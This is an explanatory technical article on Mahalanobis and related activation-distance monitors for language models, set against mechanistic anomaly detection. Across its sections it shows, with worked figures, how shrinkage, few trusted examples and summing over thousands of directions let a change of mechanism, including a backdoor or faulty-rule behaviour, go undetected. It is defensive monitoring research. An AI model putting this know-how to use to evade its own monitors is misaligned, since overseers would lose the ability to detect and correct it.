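# Why variance-weighted activation distances miss changes of mechanism confined to a few directions

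## Hidden states, trusted data and changes of mechanism

A variance-weighted activation distance measures how far a neural network's internal state on one input lies from its usual states. It scales the deviation in each direction by how much the state ordinarily varies in that direction. Researchers compute such distances inside language models to find inputs worth checking, such as a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) or an input that sets off a backdoor (a hidden trigger planted during training). The method's main appeal is that it needs no examples of misbehaviour, since people often have no examples of the failures they worry about most. It needs only a collection of inputs on which the model behaves as it should.

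The distance measures how statistically unusual a hidden state is, but its users generally want to know something causal, which is whether the model arrived at its output in the usual way. The distance can be large when the mechanism is the usual one and small when the mechanism has changed.

### The hidden state

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token position, called the hidden state or activation vector. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of component: attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process information within a single position.

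Detectors often use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. The model also produces the first token of its answer from this position. A late layer is a natural choice because it is close to the output. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues describe scoring the last layer as common practice among outlier detectors for text.

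Neither choice is settled. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages over all tokens at the second-to-last layer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained probes (simple classifiers on hidden states) to predict whether a statement was true. Probes on middle layers generalized to new situations better than probes on late layers, which sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) found preliminary evidence that jailbreaks disturb early layers most, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes) disturb middle layers most, and backdoors disturb the later half of the network most. They concluded that no single layer was enough and combined all of them.

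### Building a detector

The first step is to collect trusted inputs. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, used conversations that a second model had rated as safe. The detector's builder then runs the monitored model on the trusted inputs and summarises the resulting cloud of hidden states with its mean, or centre, and its covariance. The covariance records how much each number in the hidden state varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. For 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far more than a few hundred trusted inputs can reliably estimate, so practical detectors simplify or stabilise it.

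The detector then scores a new input by the distance of its hidden state from the mean. This is usually the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the squared deviation along each principal direction of the cloud by the variance of the trusted data in that direction. The division keeps a few directions with very high variance from dominating the score, as they do with Euclidean distance. Such dominance is a common explanation of why these detectors fail, but it doesn't explain the failures of the full Mahalanobis distance.

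The last step is to set the threshold. Feng and colleagues set theirs so that only 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind score above it, or about 22 of the 2,160 such conversations in the test set.

Min and colleagues' detector uses the same approach with much less data, 200 clean examples. It takes the change in the last token's hidden state from each layer to the next and divides the deviation of each of the 4,096 components by that component's standard deviation, ignoring how the components vary together. This gives one score per layer, and a second Mahalanobis distance, computed over the layer scores, merges them into a single number. An example used to fit a detector tends to score lower than a fresh one, so at the merging stage the team refits the statistics 200 times, each time leaving out one example and scoring it with the statistics from the rest. The threshold is the 90th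 percentile of those scores, which aims at 10% false alarms. In the backdoor tests, the average false-alarm rate on clean inputs was between 12.5% and 15.7%, depending on the model, so a threshold fitted to a small trusted set can exceed its target by half even on ordinary inputs.

### False-positive rate and AUROC

Suppose five normal inputs score 58, 61, 63, 66 and 76, and four anomalous ones score 62, 70, 75 and 81. With the threshold at 72, the detector flags one of the five normal inputs, a false-positive rate of 20%, and catches two of the four anomalous ones, a recall of 50%. Raising the threshold to 80 lowers the false-positive rate to zero and the recall to 25%.

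AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The example has four anomalous and five normal inputs, which form 20 pairs. The anomalous score of 62 exceeds two of the normal scores, 70 and 75 exceed four each, and 81 exceeds all five. The anomalous input therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that anomalous inputs tend to score lower than normal ones.

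Mallen and colleagues report AUROC because the right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, so any particular choice would be arbitrary. But a respectable AUROC can hide poor performance at the strict thresholds a deployed monitor needs. In the example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 finds only one anomaly in four once its operator tolerates no false alarms, because the threshold then has to lie above the normal score of 76. Operators have good reason to be strict, because a service that handles a million normal inputs a day would produce ten thousand false alarms a day at a false-positive rate of 1%.

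### Unusual states and unusual mechanisms

Paul Christiano gave the causal question its standard formulation in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has computed internally but may not output.) Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts very well what the cameras will show over the next hour. In all the training data, when the diamond appears on camera, it does so because it is there. Light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so each frame resembles the last. The system then predicts that the diamond will appear on camera in some new situation. The diamond may still be there, or a robber may tamper with the cameras or swap in a fake between two frames. The predicted images can be identical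 in all these cases, so inspecting the output cannot distinguish them. Inspecting the internal computation might, if the system represents the tampering while predicting the images.

Christiano's general version starts from a function f, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the predicted images show a safe diamond. On a trusted dataset, f varies about its average, and some set of mechanisms inside the model explains that variation. For a new input x*, mechanistic anomaly detection tries to determine how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] those mechanisms account for, and how much has some new cause. The definition concerns how the model handles the input, and Christiano points out that a model may process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally.

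A mechanism can be abnormal without being bad. If nobody tried to rob the vault in the training data, then a clever defence that stops a robber is also a new reason for the diamond to be safe, and Christiano concedes that a detector could flag it as strongly as a tampered camera. Even with a perfect detector of changed mechanisms, someone would still have to decide which changes are bad.

Language models can also produce the same output through different mechanisms. In one of Christiano's examples, a model is asked whether at least one of two statements is true, and it may answer "yes" because of the first statement or because of the second. Lindsey and colleagues traced a real case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. Part of the computation takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital.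 When the researchers suppressed the internal features representing Texas and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer. A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside it. Two mechanisms can therefore support one answer on a single prompt, and a change of mechanism may be a shift in how much each contributes rather than a complete switch from one to the other.

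Such tracing gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For most inputs, nobody can check which mechanism the model used. Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is also no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and he suspects that finding one is the biggest part of the problem. Detectors built on a mean and a covariance avoid this problem by using a statistical description of the hidden states that occur on trusted inputs instead of an explanation of the model's behaviour on them.

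### Four combinations

Researchers train models to answer in two ways so that they know the right answer in advance. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. Two of the cells below come from their results, and a third comes from the Swahili test of Feng and colleagues.

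| | Same mechanism as on trusted inputs | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical hidden state** | *Correct pass.* A safe English conversation of the familiar kind. At the threshold of Feng and colleagues, 99% of these go through. | *Silent miss.* A model labels a review positive because it contains a word from a list of positive words, whatever the review as a whole conveys. Johnston and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.541. |
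| **Atypical hidden state** | *False alarm.* A harmless conversation, machine-translated into Swahili. The monitor of Feng and colleagues flagged 98.4% of these. | *Correct alarm.* A model accepts "41 + 27 = 78" because the first digit is one too high, as its faulty rule requires. Johnston and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.000. |

The silent miss is the more worrying error for anyone who relies on the detector for safety, because nothing prompts a second look. In the review example, a glowing review full of positive words gets the same label from either rule, so the output doesn't reveal which rule the model used. The figure of 0.541 compares faulty-rule prompts with normal prompts on equally hard questions, but the trusted set held only easy ones. Both groups may therefore lie some way from the trusted mean, and the figure shows only that the faulty rule added almost nothing to that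 distance.

The false-alarm cell rests on an inference from other models that the guard model's underlying computation stays much the same across languages. The monitor added a Mahalanobis score to the output of this guard model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations, so the distance must account for the alarms. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models on several mixtures of languages and found highly similar internal features across them, with language-specific processing emerging in the later layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes shared features in Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. If the guard model handles Swahili the same way, a detector on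 its final layer reads activations where the languages differ most. The distance measures how unusual an activation is relative to the trusted set, and adding just 20 Swahili conversations to that set reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.6%.

### The linking assumption

A distance between hidden states can reveal a change of mechanism only if the change leaves a statistical trace. Johnston and colleagues hypothesise that anomalous examples do this by making the network behave in ways that are outliers relative to its normal behaviour.

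A weak form of the hypothesis is nearly certain. If a network computes an answer by a different route, some of its internal numbers must differ somewhere. For a detector to notice, the difference must appear at the layer and token position it uses, move the hidden state somewhere that trusted inputs do not already go, and be large enough to show up in a score that adds together thousands of ordinary fluctuations. The usual preference for late layers may make the first condition harder to meet, since two routes that both end in "Austin" have to deliver much the same thing to the part of the network that produces the word.

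Results are mixed. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, a progress note from the group that ran the Llama experiments, reports that successful detection depended largely on the distance between the average hidden states of the two modes of answering, relative to the overall spread. Some of the Llama models had clearly learned the faulty rule but still showed little separation. The group took this as a sign that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that the group's methods would not reliably detect. It is therefore an open question when the hypothesis holds for each kind of change, and the answer depends first of all on how a distance weights the directions in which a hidden state can move.

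## How each distance weighs the directions

A hidden state with 4,096 numbers can move in 4,096 independent directions, and trusted inputs move it much further in some of them than in others. The usual distances add up squared deviations over these directions, but they differ in how much weight they give each one. These weights determine how much a given change of mechanism can raise the score.

### One sum with different weights

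Let x be the hidden state of a new input, μ the trusted mean and Σ the trusted covariance matrix. The principal directions u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on are the eigenvectors of Σ. They are perpendicular axes, and the trusted deviations along any two of them are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the trusted data along uᵢ. The new hidden state deviates from the mean along this axis by yᵢ = uᵢ · (x − μ), the dot product of the axis with the whole deviation. The score is then

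score(x) = w₁y₁² + w₂y₂² + w₃y₃² + …

with one term for each of the d dimensions.

Setting every weight to 1 gives the squared Euclidean distance. The Mahalanobis distance usually appears as (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which hides the weights. Inverting a covariance matrix keeps its eigenvectors and turns each eigenvalue λᵢ into 1/λᵢ, so the expression equals the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ. (Strictly, this is the squared distance. Taking the square root would not change which of two inputs scores higher, so the scores below stay squared.)

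Whitening leads to the same result. Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, present it as the many-variable version of the z-score, which is a measurement minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Standardizing each number of the hidden state separately would leave the numbers correlated, so whitening multiplies the whole deviation from the mean by Σ^(−1/2). The trusted data then have variance one in every direction and no correlations, and the Euclidean distance in the whitened space is the Mahalanobis distance in the original one.

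The diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which the detector of Min and colleagues applies within each layer, uses the variance of each stored number but not the correlations between them. Suppose two components of a hidden state each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99 on trusted inputs, so they almost always rise and fall together. One new input raises both by 1, and another raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The diagonal distance gives both inputs a score of 2. The full distance gives about 1 to the first input and 200 to the second, because trusted inputs have a variance of only 0.01 along the direction in which the second input moves. A change of mechanism that breaks a correlation but leaves each number in its usual range therefore barely raises the diagonal distance. The diagonal distance is a weighted sum along the principal directions only if these coincide with the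 stored coordinates.

Johnston and colleagues tried a diagonal version too, but on the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They also tried a Mahalanobis distance that uses only the top principal components and so gives every other direction zero weight.

Shrinkage changes the variances before the division. The standard formula, given in scikit-learn's *Covariance estimation* documentation, multiplies the estimated covariance by 1 − α and adds α times the mean variance to the variance in every direction. The mean variance, λ̄, is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of dimensions. A similar method, the ridge, adds a fixed constant ε to every variance without rescaling it first.

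| Distance | Weight on the squared deviation along direction i | Average contribution of direction i on trusted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | λᵢ |
| Full Mahalanobis | 1/λᵢ | 1 |
| Top k components only | 1/λᵢ for the k largest variances, otherwise 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Shrunk Mahalanobis | 1/((1 − α)λᵢ + αλ̄) | from near 0 up to just under 1/(1 − α) |
| Mahalanobis with a ridge | 1/(λᵢ + ε) | from near 0 up to just under 1 |

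### Average share and sensitivity

The last column of the table follows from the definition of variance. On trusted inputs yᵢ² averages λᵢ, so direction i contributes wᵢλᵢ to the average score. In the Euclidean distance this is λᵢ, so a direction with ten thousand times the variance of another contributes ten thousand times as much. In the full Mahalanobis distance the variance cancels and every direction contributes 1, so the average score of a trusted input is the number of dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama-3-8B.

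The weights also determine how sensitive each distance is to a change of mechanism. Suppose a different mechanism shifts the hidden state by δ along direction i and leaves its ordinary fluctuations unchanged. The squared deviation becomes (yᵢ + δ)² = yᵢ² + 2yᵢδ + δ². The middle term averages to zero, so the shift raises the average score by wᵢδ². This increase is δ² in every direction for the Euclidean distance and δ²/λᵢ for the full Mahalanobis distance. The full Mahalanobis distance is therefore most sensitive to shifts in the directions where the trusted data vary least.

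High-variance directions therefore dominate the Euclidean distance but not the full Mahalanobis distance, although they are commonly said to dominate both. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) already drew this contrast in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*

The confusion persists in recent work. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) group the Mahalanobis distance with the Euclidean distance to the nearest trusted examples. They argue that high-variance directions dominate standard distances, which give little weight to the low-variance directions that distinguish normal from unfamiliar images. Their theorem on this point covers only the Euclidean nearest-neighbour score.

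They then give a separate, better argument about the Mahalanobis distance with a ridge ε, which caps each direction's weight at 1/ε. If normal and unfamiliar images both deviate very little in the low-variance directions, the capped weight cannot turn the small difference between them into a large one. But the argument depends on the size of ε. As ε approaches zero, the cap disappears, and a deviation that is tiny in absolute terms can still be very large relative to the trusted variance.

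Their own measurements suggest that the low-variance directions did carry information about unfamiliar images. They trained image classifiers on eight datasets, each restricted to one kind of image, such as satellite photographs or microscope slides. In six of the eight, 64 of the 2,048 directions held more than 88% of the variance. Yet in 28 of 30 runs on those six datasets, and in all ten runs on the other two, unfamiliar images deviated more, on average, outside the directions that separate the classes. An average difference does not guarantee good detection, but it makes the regularization a more plausible cause than the division by variance.

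### Three directions, one unit each

If a hidden state has only three principal directions, with variances of 100, 1 and 0.01, its standard deviations along them are 10, 1 and 0.1. A shift of one unit along the first direction is a tenth of a standard deviation, well within ordinary fluctuations. The same shift along the third is ten standard deviations, which trusted inputs would almost never reach if their deviations followed a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution.

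The table gives how much each shift adds to the score on average. The last column gives the score's standard deviation on trusted inputs, assuming Gaussian deviations, because an increase of 1 is small if the score ordinarily varies by 100.

| Distance | Shift where variance is 100 | Shift where variance is 1 | Shift where variance is 0.01 | Ordinary spread of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 141 |
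| Full Mahalanobis | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 2.4 |
| Top two components only | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Mahalanobis with 10% shrinkage | 0.011 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.6 |

The Euclidean distance adds the same amount for each shift, but that amount is small compared with the fluctuations in the high-variance first direction, which supplies 99% of the average trusted score of 101. The full Mahalanobis distance makes the shift in the low-variance third direction easy to detect, because it adds 100 to a score that averages 3. It adds almost nothing for the shift in the first direction, so a change of mechanism along a high-variance direction can go unnoticed. However, a shift of one standard deviation adds 1 to the full distance in any direction, whether that means ten units in the first or a tenth of a unit in the third.

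Shrinkage nearly removes the sensitivity to the quiet direction. The mean variance is (100 + 1 + 0.01)/3, or about 33.7. With α at 10%, the three variances become:

- 0.9 × 100 + 3.37 = 93.4
- 0.9 × 1 + 3.37 = 4.27
- 0.9 × 0.01 + 3.37 = 3.38

Dividing one squared unit by each of these variances gives the last row of the table. The quiet direction's true variance of 0.01 now hardly matters, because shrinkage raises every variance to at least 3.37. A shift of ten standard deviations in that direction adds only 0.30 to a score that ordinarily varies by 1.6, so it can't be distinguished from noise.

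Much lighter shrinkage still has a large effect. At 1%, the shift in the quiet direction adds about 2.9 instead of 100, and at 0.1% it adds about 23. This happens because the loud direction raises the mean variance, and shrinkage adds a fraction of that mean to the variance of every direction. If a model's hidden states have a few directions of extreme variance, even a small amount of shrinkage can add more variance to most of the other directions than they had to begin with.

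The shrunk distance partly restores the dominance of the loud direction, which people wrongly attribute to the full Mahalanobis distance. On trusted inputs, its three directions contribute on average about 1.07, 0.23 and 0.003 to the score. The loud direction therefore accounts for 82% of the total, compared with 99% for the Euclidean distance and a third for the full Mahalanobis distance. The shrunk distance weights directions with variance well above the floor much as the Mahalanobis distance does, and it gives nearly equal weight to directions with variance well below the floor, as the Euclidean distance does. A score reported as "Mahalanobis" may fall anywhere between the two, depending on a regularization setting that readers can easily overlook.

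In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) write the Mahalanobis score as the squared Euclidean length of the deviation multiplied by a "stretch" factor. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, describes inputs unlike the training data.) The stretch factor is an average of 1/λᵢ, weighted by the fraction of the squared deviation that lies along each direction. For the one-unit shifts above, the length is always 1 and the stretch ranges from 0.01 to 100. Two hidden states at the same Euclidean distance from the mean can therefore differ ten-thousandfold in Mahalanobis score purely because they lie in different directions from it.

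In the image models the team studied, length and stretch tended to offset each other on normal inputs, because longer deviations mostly pointed in directions with higher variance. When the team rotated the deviations at random, which keeps their lengths and changes only their directions, the variability of the stretch factor changed a great deal, as the formula predicts.

### Fewer trusted examples than dimensions

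The full Mahalanobis distance also depends on having enough trusted examples. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) note in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* that a covariance matrix estimated from n examples has rank at most n − 1, where the rank is the number of directions with non-zero variance. Two hundred trusted examples in 4,096 dimensions therefore leave at least 3,897 directions with zero sample variance. The model's hidden states probably do vary in many of these directions on other ordinary inputs.

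If the trusted data has zero variance in some directions, the full Mahalanobis distance would divide by zero. A common fix is to use the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and gives the empty directions a weight of zero. A deviation in an empty direction then adds nothing to the score, although it is arguably the most suspicious kind, since no trusted input has deviated that way. *Time Series Classification by Class-Specific Mahalanobis Distance Measures* (2010) points out that the resulting matrix is still singular, so two different points can be at distance zero from each other, whereas shrinkage produces a true metric. One of the scores used by Johnston and colleagues compares the probability of a hidden state under a Gaussian fitted to the trusted data with its probability under one fitted to the test data. Before computing this score, they projected the data onto the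 directions with non-zero trusted variance, which removed any change outside those directions.

Adding a ridge ε to the covariance gives a weight of 1/ε to every empty direction, meaning one in which the trusted examples don't vary. The score is then roughly the Mahalanobis distance within the directions the examples cover, plus the squared Euclidean distance outside them multiplied by 1/ε. If ε is very small, the second term dominates, and ordinary new inputs score as outliers because they vary in directions where the 200 trusted examples happened not to. If ε is large, the detector loses sensitivity to low-variance directions among the covered ones as well. No value of ε can make up for not knowing how much normal inputs vary in the empty directions.

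Pires and Branco proved that when there are at least n − 1 dimensions and no redundant examples, the pseudo-inverse puts all n fitted examples at the same distance from the mean, (n − 1)/√n, whatever the data. For 200 examples, that distance is 14.07. This happens because whitening stretches the data until the variance is equal in all directions. Any three points that form a triangle in a plane then form an equilateral one, with its corners equally far from the centre. Four points in space form a regular tetrahedron, and the same holds in higher dimensions.

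The builder of a detector therefore cannot use these distances to find a contaminated example in the trusted set, because the bad example has exactly the same distance as the good ones. The builder also cannot set a threshold from the scores of the fitted examples, since all the percentiles are the same number. The threshold has to come from inputs not used in the fit.

Having slightly more examples than dimensions does not solve the problem. Pires and Branco show that the average squared distance of the fitted examples is (n − 1)d/n as long as d is at most n − 1, and that no fitted example can have a squared distance above (n − 1)²/n. With 5,000 trusted examples in 4,096 dimensions, the average is about 4,095 and the maximum 4,998, so no fitted example can score far above the average. New inputs from the same source have no such limit. If the data are Gaussian, the expected squared distance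 of a new input is d(n − 1)(1 + 1/n)/(n − d − 2), or about 22,700, more than five times the average for the fitted examples. This happens even though the covariance is invertible and none of the inputs is anomalous. The inflation comes from the directions with the smallest estimated variances, which the sample understates, so their weights are far too large.

Statisticians have a general version of this result. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) notes that when the number of dimensions is fixed, the classical estimate of the distance becomes exact as data accumulate. When the number of dimensions is high relative to the sample size, the sample covariance is an inconsistent estimate of the true covariance, so its error may not vanish as data accumulate, and the classical distance may not be the best choice.

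Talur and colleagues at Amazon measured how much a poor covariance estimate hurts detection with a text model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional hidden states, to recognise what a chatbot's user wants, using only 60 examples, five of each kind of request. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect requests of an unknown kind. The AUROC was 0.850 when they estimated the covariance from the same 60 examples, and 0.989 when they estimated it from about 30,000. The model was trained identically in both cases, so its hidden states already contained the information needed for the higher score, but the poor covariance estimate failed to use it.

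The team blames the non-invertible covariance, but their results don't quite fit that explanation. Most of the improvement came by about 400 examples, when at least 369 of the 768 directions still had no variance. It seems more likely that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate the directions that mattered for this task.

They also tested remedies for having fewer than 30,000 examples. The table gives the AUROC for three settings, including a coarser version of the first dataset with only three kinds of request. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which calculates α from the data, gave almost the same results as fixing α at 10%.

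| Examples used for the covariance | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | 10% shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (twelve kinds of request) | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| 15 (three kinds of request) | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| 1,500 (150 kinds of request) | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

When examples are scarce, shrinkage helps a lot, and so does ignoring the correlations, presumably because 15 or 60 examples are too few to estimate well how 768 numbers vary together. This advantage disappears with 1,500 examples, about twice the number of dimensions. In the first setting, shrinkage closes about two thirds of the gap between 60 and 30,000 examples.

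These gains are real, but the task was to detect requests on unfamiliar subjects, which probably shift many directions at once. A detector that is insensitive to the lowest-variance directions can still detect such requests if higher-variance directions also contain the signal. It would miss a change of mechanism confined to a few low-variance directions, and a benchmark of unfamiliar subjects would not reveal this weakness.

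The Ledoit–Wolf method does not remove this difficulty. It picks the α that minimises the expected squared error between the shrunk covariance and the true one, and squared error depends on absolute differences. In the three-direction example, replacing a variance of 0.01 by 3.38 is a smaller absolute error than replacing 100 by 93.4. But in a distance that divides by these variances, the first error changes a weight by a factor of more than 300 and the second by 7%.

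Practitioners shrink the covariance anyway to keep distances stable. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) applies the same formula to language-model representations so that nearly singular directions do not produce artificially large scores. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) compares a monitor with and without shrinkage. For one type of detector, shrinkage reduced what looked like excessive alerts, especially in the version trained on one dataset. Alert rates stayed high for versions trained on a different dataset, which the paper takes as a sign that the new recordings really were unfamiliar. The paper describes shrinkage as trading some geometric specificity for stable distances. With few trusted examples, a very large score in a low-variance direction may come from a badly underestimated variance or from a real change, and the two cannot be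 distinguished from the score alone.

### Which directions do the detecting

Whether losing the low-variance directions matters depends on where normal and anomalous inputs differ. The most detailed evidence comes from image classifiers. Kamoi and Kobayashi took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to detect photographs of house numbers from another dataset. They split the Mahalanobis sum over the network's 512-dimensional final features into one part for the nine directions with the highest variance, which together held about 70% of the total variance, and another for the remaining 503.

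| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full Mahalanobis | 0.9392 |
| Components 10 to 512 only | 0.9405 |
| First nine components only | 0.8809 |
| Euclidean | 0.8933 |

The score computed from only the low-variance directions did as well as the score from all directions, and the score from only the high-variance directions did slightly worse than the Euclidean distance. These scores measured the distance to the nearest class mean. Using a single mean for all the trusted data, which is closer to what monitors of language models do, gave the same AUROC of 0.9392.

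The network's actual task, classifying photographs, depended instead mostly on the first nine components. A simple classifier using only those nine labelled 94.1% of the photographs correctly, the same share as one using all 512. A classifier using components 10 to 512 labelled 20.5% correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis distance works well because of information that the network barely uses to classify.

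The nine directions that nearly determine the network's answer supply nine of the 512 equal shares in the average score, less than 2%, and removing them did not make detection worse. The score was good at detecting house numbers as unusual pictures, but that doesn't show that it would detect an ordinary picture for which the network reached its answer by an unusual mechanism.

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) found the signal in the high-variance directions instead. It used a network trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and tried to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. Here the anomalous images are much more like the normal ones. They differed clearly in the 120 directions with the highest variance and hardly at all in the rest. Mahalanobis distance sums over all directions, so ordinary fluctuations in the rest obscured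 the difference. The AUROC was only 0.750, and the paper proposed a relative Mahalanobis distance to cancel the contribution of the uninformative directions.

The two results are compatible, because they concern different networks and different anomalies. House numbers look unlike anything in CIFAR-10 and may disturb directions that barely vary across normal photographs. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal mostly has the ordinary properties of photographs, but differs in the features the network uses to distinguish classes. *MaRS* (2026), which applies the Mahalanobis distance to residuals, or leftover deviations, reports a weaker version of Kamoi and Kobayashi's result. Fewer than a third of its components hold over 90% of the normal variance, and the ratio of anomalous to normal deviations is 1.64 times as large in the other components as in those.

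Janiak and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for a pattern across a wide range of modern image models. They fitted the distance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on five collections of unfamiliar images. They then recomputed the score using only the K highest-variance directions, or only the K lowest, varying K. Some models did best with a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer, trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, did best with mainly low-variance directions. Even a large average difference between normal and unfamiliar images in many directions did not guarantee good detection.

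The same formula's overall performance also varied widely between models. The team measured the false-positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true-positive rate, averaged over the five collections, and found that it ranged from 25.3% to 56.5% across 22 models. It was 53.2% for the vision transformer just mentioned and 35.7% for the same kind of model after further training on standard ImageNet. Further training can therefore change how well a distance works even when the formula and the trusted images stay the same.

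Two properties of the trusted data partly predicted these differences. The first is the local dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point, which the team estimated from the distances to each point's 50 nearest neighbours. The second is the spectral slope, which measures how steeply the logarithm of the variance falls from one principal direction to the next within a class. A lower product of the two was associated with better detection across models and across variants of the distance. Both properties can be measured without anomalous examples, so a detector's builder could check them in advance.

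The product is less reliable for improving a particular model. The team divided each feature vector by a power of its own length and chose the power based on how the product changed. For most models, this rule gave the power at which the product was highest, even though models with a low product tend to be good at detection. The researchers acknowledge that a pattern across models need not hold within one. Averaged over 21 models, their rule lowered the false-positive rate from 40.4% to 37.2%, while scaling every vector to length one lowered it to 37.6%.

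## A change in a few directions is lost in the sum

The Mahalanobis distance sometimes fails because there are too few trusted examples or too much shrinkage. But even if the hidden states were Gaussian, with a mean and covariance known exactly and no need for shrinkage, it would still miss most moderate changes in a single direction, because it adds the squared deviation in that direction to the ordinary fluctuations in thousands of others.

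### The score of a normal input

On trusted inputs, the entries z₁, z₂, …, z_d of the whitened hidden state are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is the sum of their squares, so its mean is d. Each square has a variance of 3 − 1² = 2, because the fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable averages 3. The variances of independent quantities add, so the score has a variance of 2d. The score follows the chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, a textbook result that *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019) presents as a natural basis for detecting outliers.

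Suppose a different mechanism adds a fixed amount mᵢ to each zᵢ. Let s be the length of this shift after whitening, so that s² is the sum of the mᵢ². For a shift along one principal direction, s is the number of standard deviations by which the hidden state moves. The shift raises the mean score by s², and the cross terms 2mᵢzᵢ raise the variance slightly, from 2d to 2d + 4s². The orientation of the shift does not affect the distribution of scores, because a whitened Gaussian is symmetric in every direction. For example, a shift of length 5 along one axis produces exactly the same distribution of scores as a shift of length 5 spread over a thousand axes.

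Detection therefore depends on the size of s² relative to √(2d), the ordinary spread of the score. Adding dimensions that the new mechanism does not affect increases the spread without changing s².

### Five standard deviations in one of 4,096 directions

With 4,096 dimensions, the score of a normal input has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √8,192, or about 90.5. If the scores followed a bell curve, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would be 2.326 standard deviations, or 210.6, above the mean. The chi-square distribution is slightly skewed to the right, which adds about 3. The threshold is therefore about 4,309.5, or 213.5 above the mean.

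Suppose a change of mechanism shifts the activations by five standard deviations along one direction. The shift would be obvious in that direction alone, since a Gaussian variable falls that far from its mean less than once in a million draws. But it adds only 25 to the score. The average shifted input still scores 188.5 below the threshold, and the detector flags 2.0% of shifted inputs, compared with 1% of normal ones. The AUROC is 0.58.

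A builder who knew the direction and sign of the shift could measure the deviation along that direction alone and flag anything above 2.326. This test catches 99.6% of the shifted inputs at the same false-positive rate (99.2% if the sign is unknown). The hidden state therefore contains the information needed to detect the shift, but summing across directions loses it.

Usually nobody knows the direction in advance. An alternative is to check all 4,096 whitened coordinates and flag an input if the largest absolute value exceeds a threshold. Because any coordinate can cause a false alarm, the threshold has to rise to 4.71 standard deviations. If the shift lies exactly along one coordinate, that coordinate exceeds the threshold 61% of the time, and chance alarms from the other coordinates bring the detection rate to 62%.

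The table gives the share of shifted inputs that each test catches, always at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Shift along one coordinate, in standard deviations | Whole-vector score | Largest coordinate | Known direction and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 5% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 62% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 11% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 15 | 55% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
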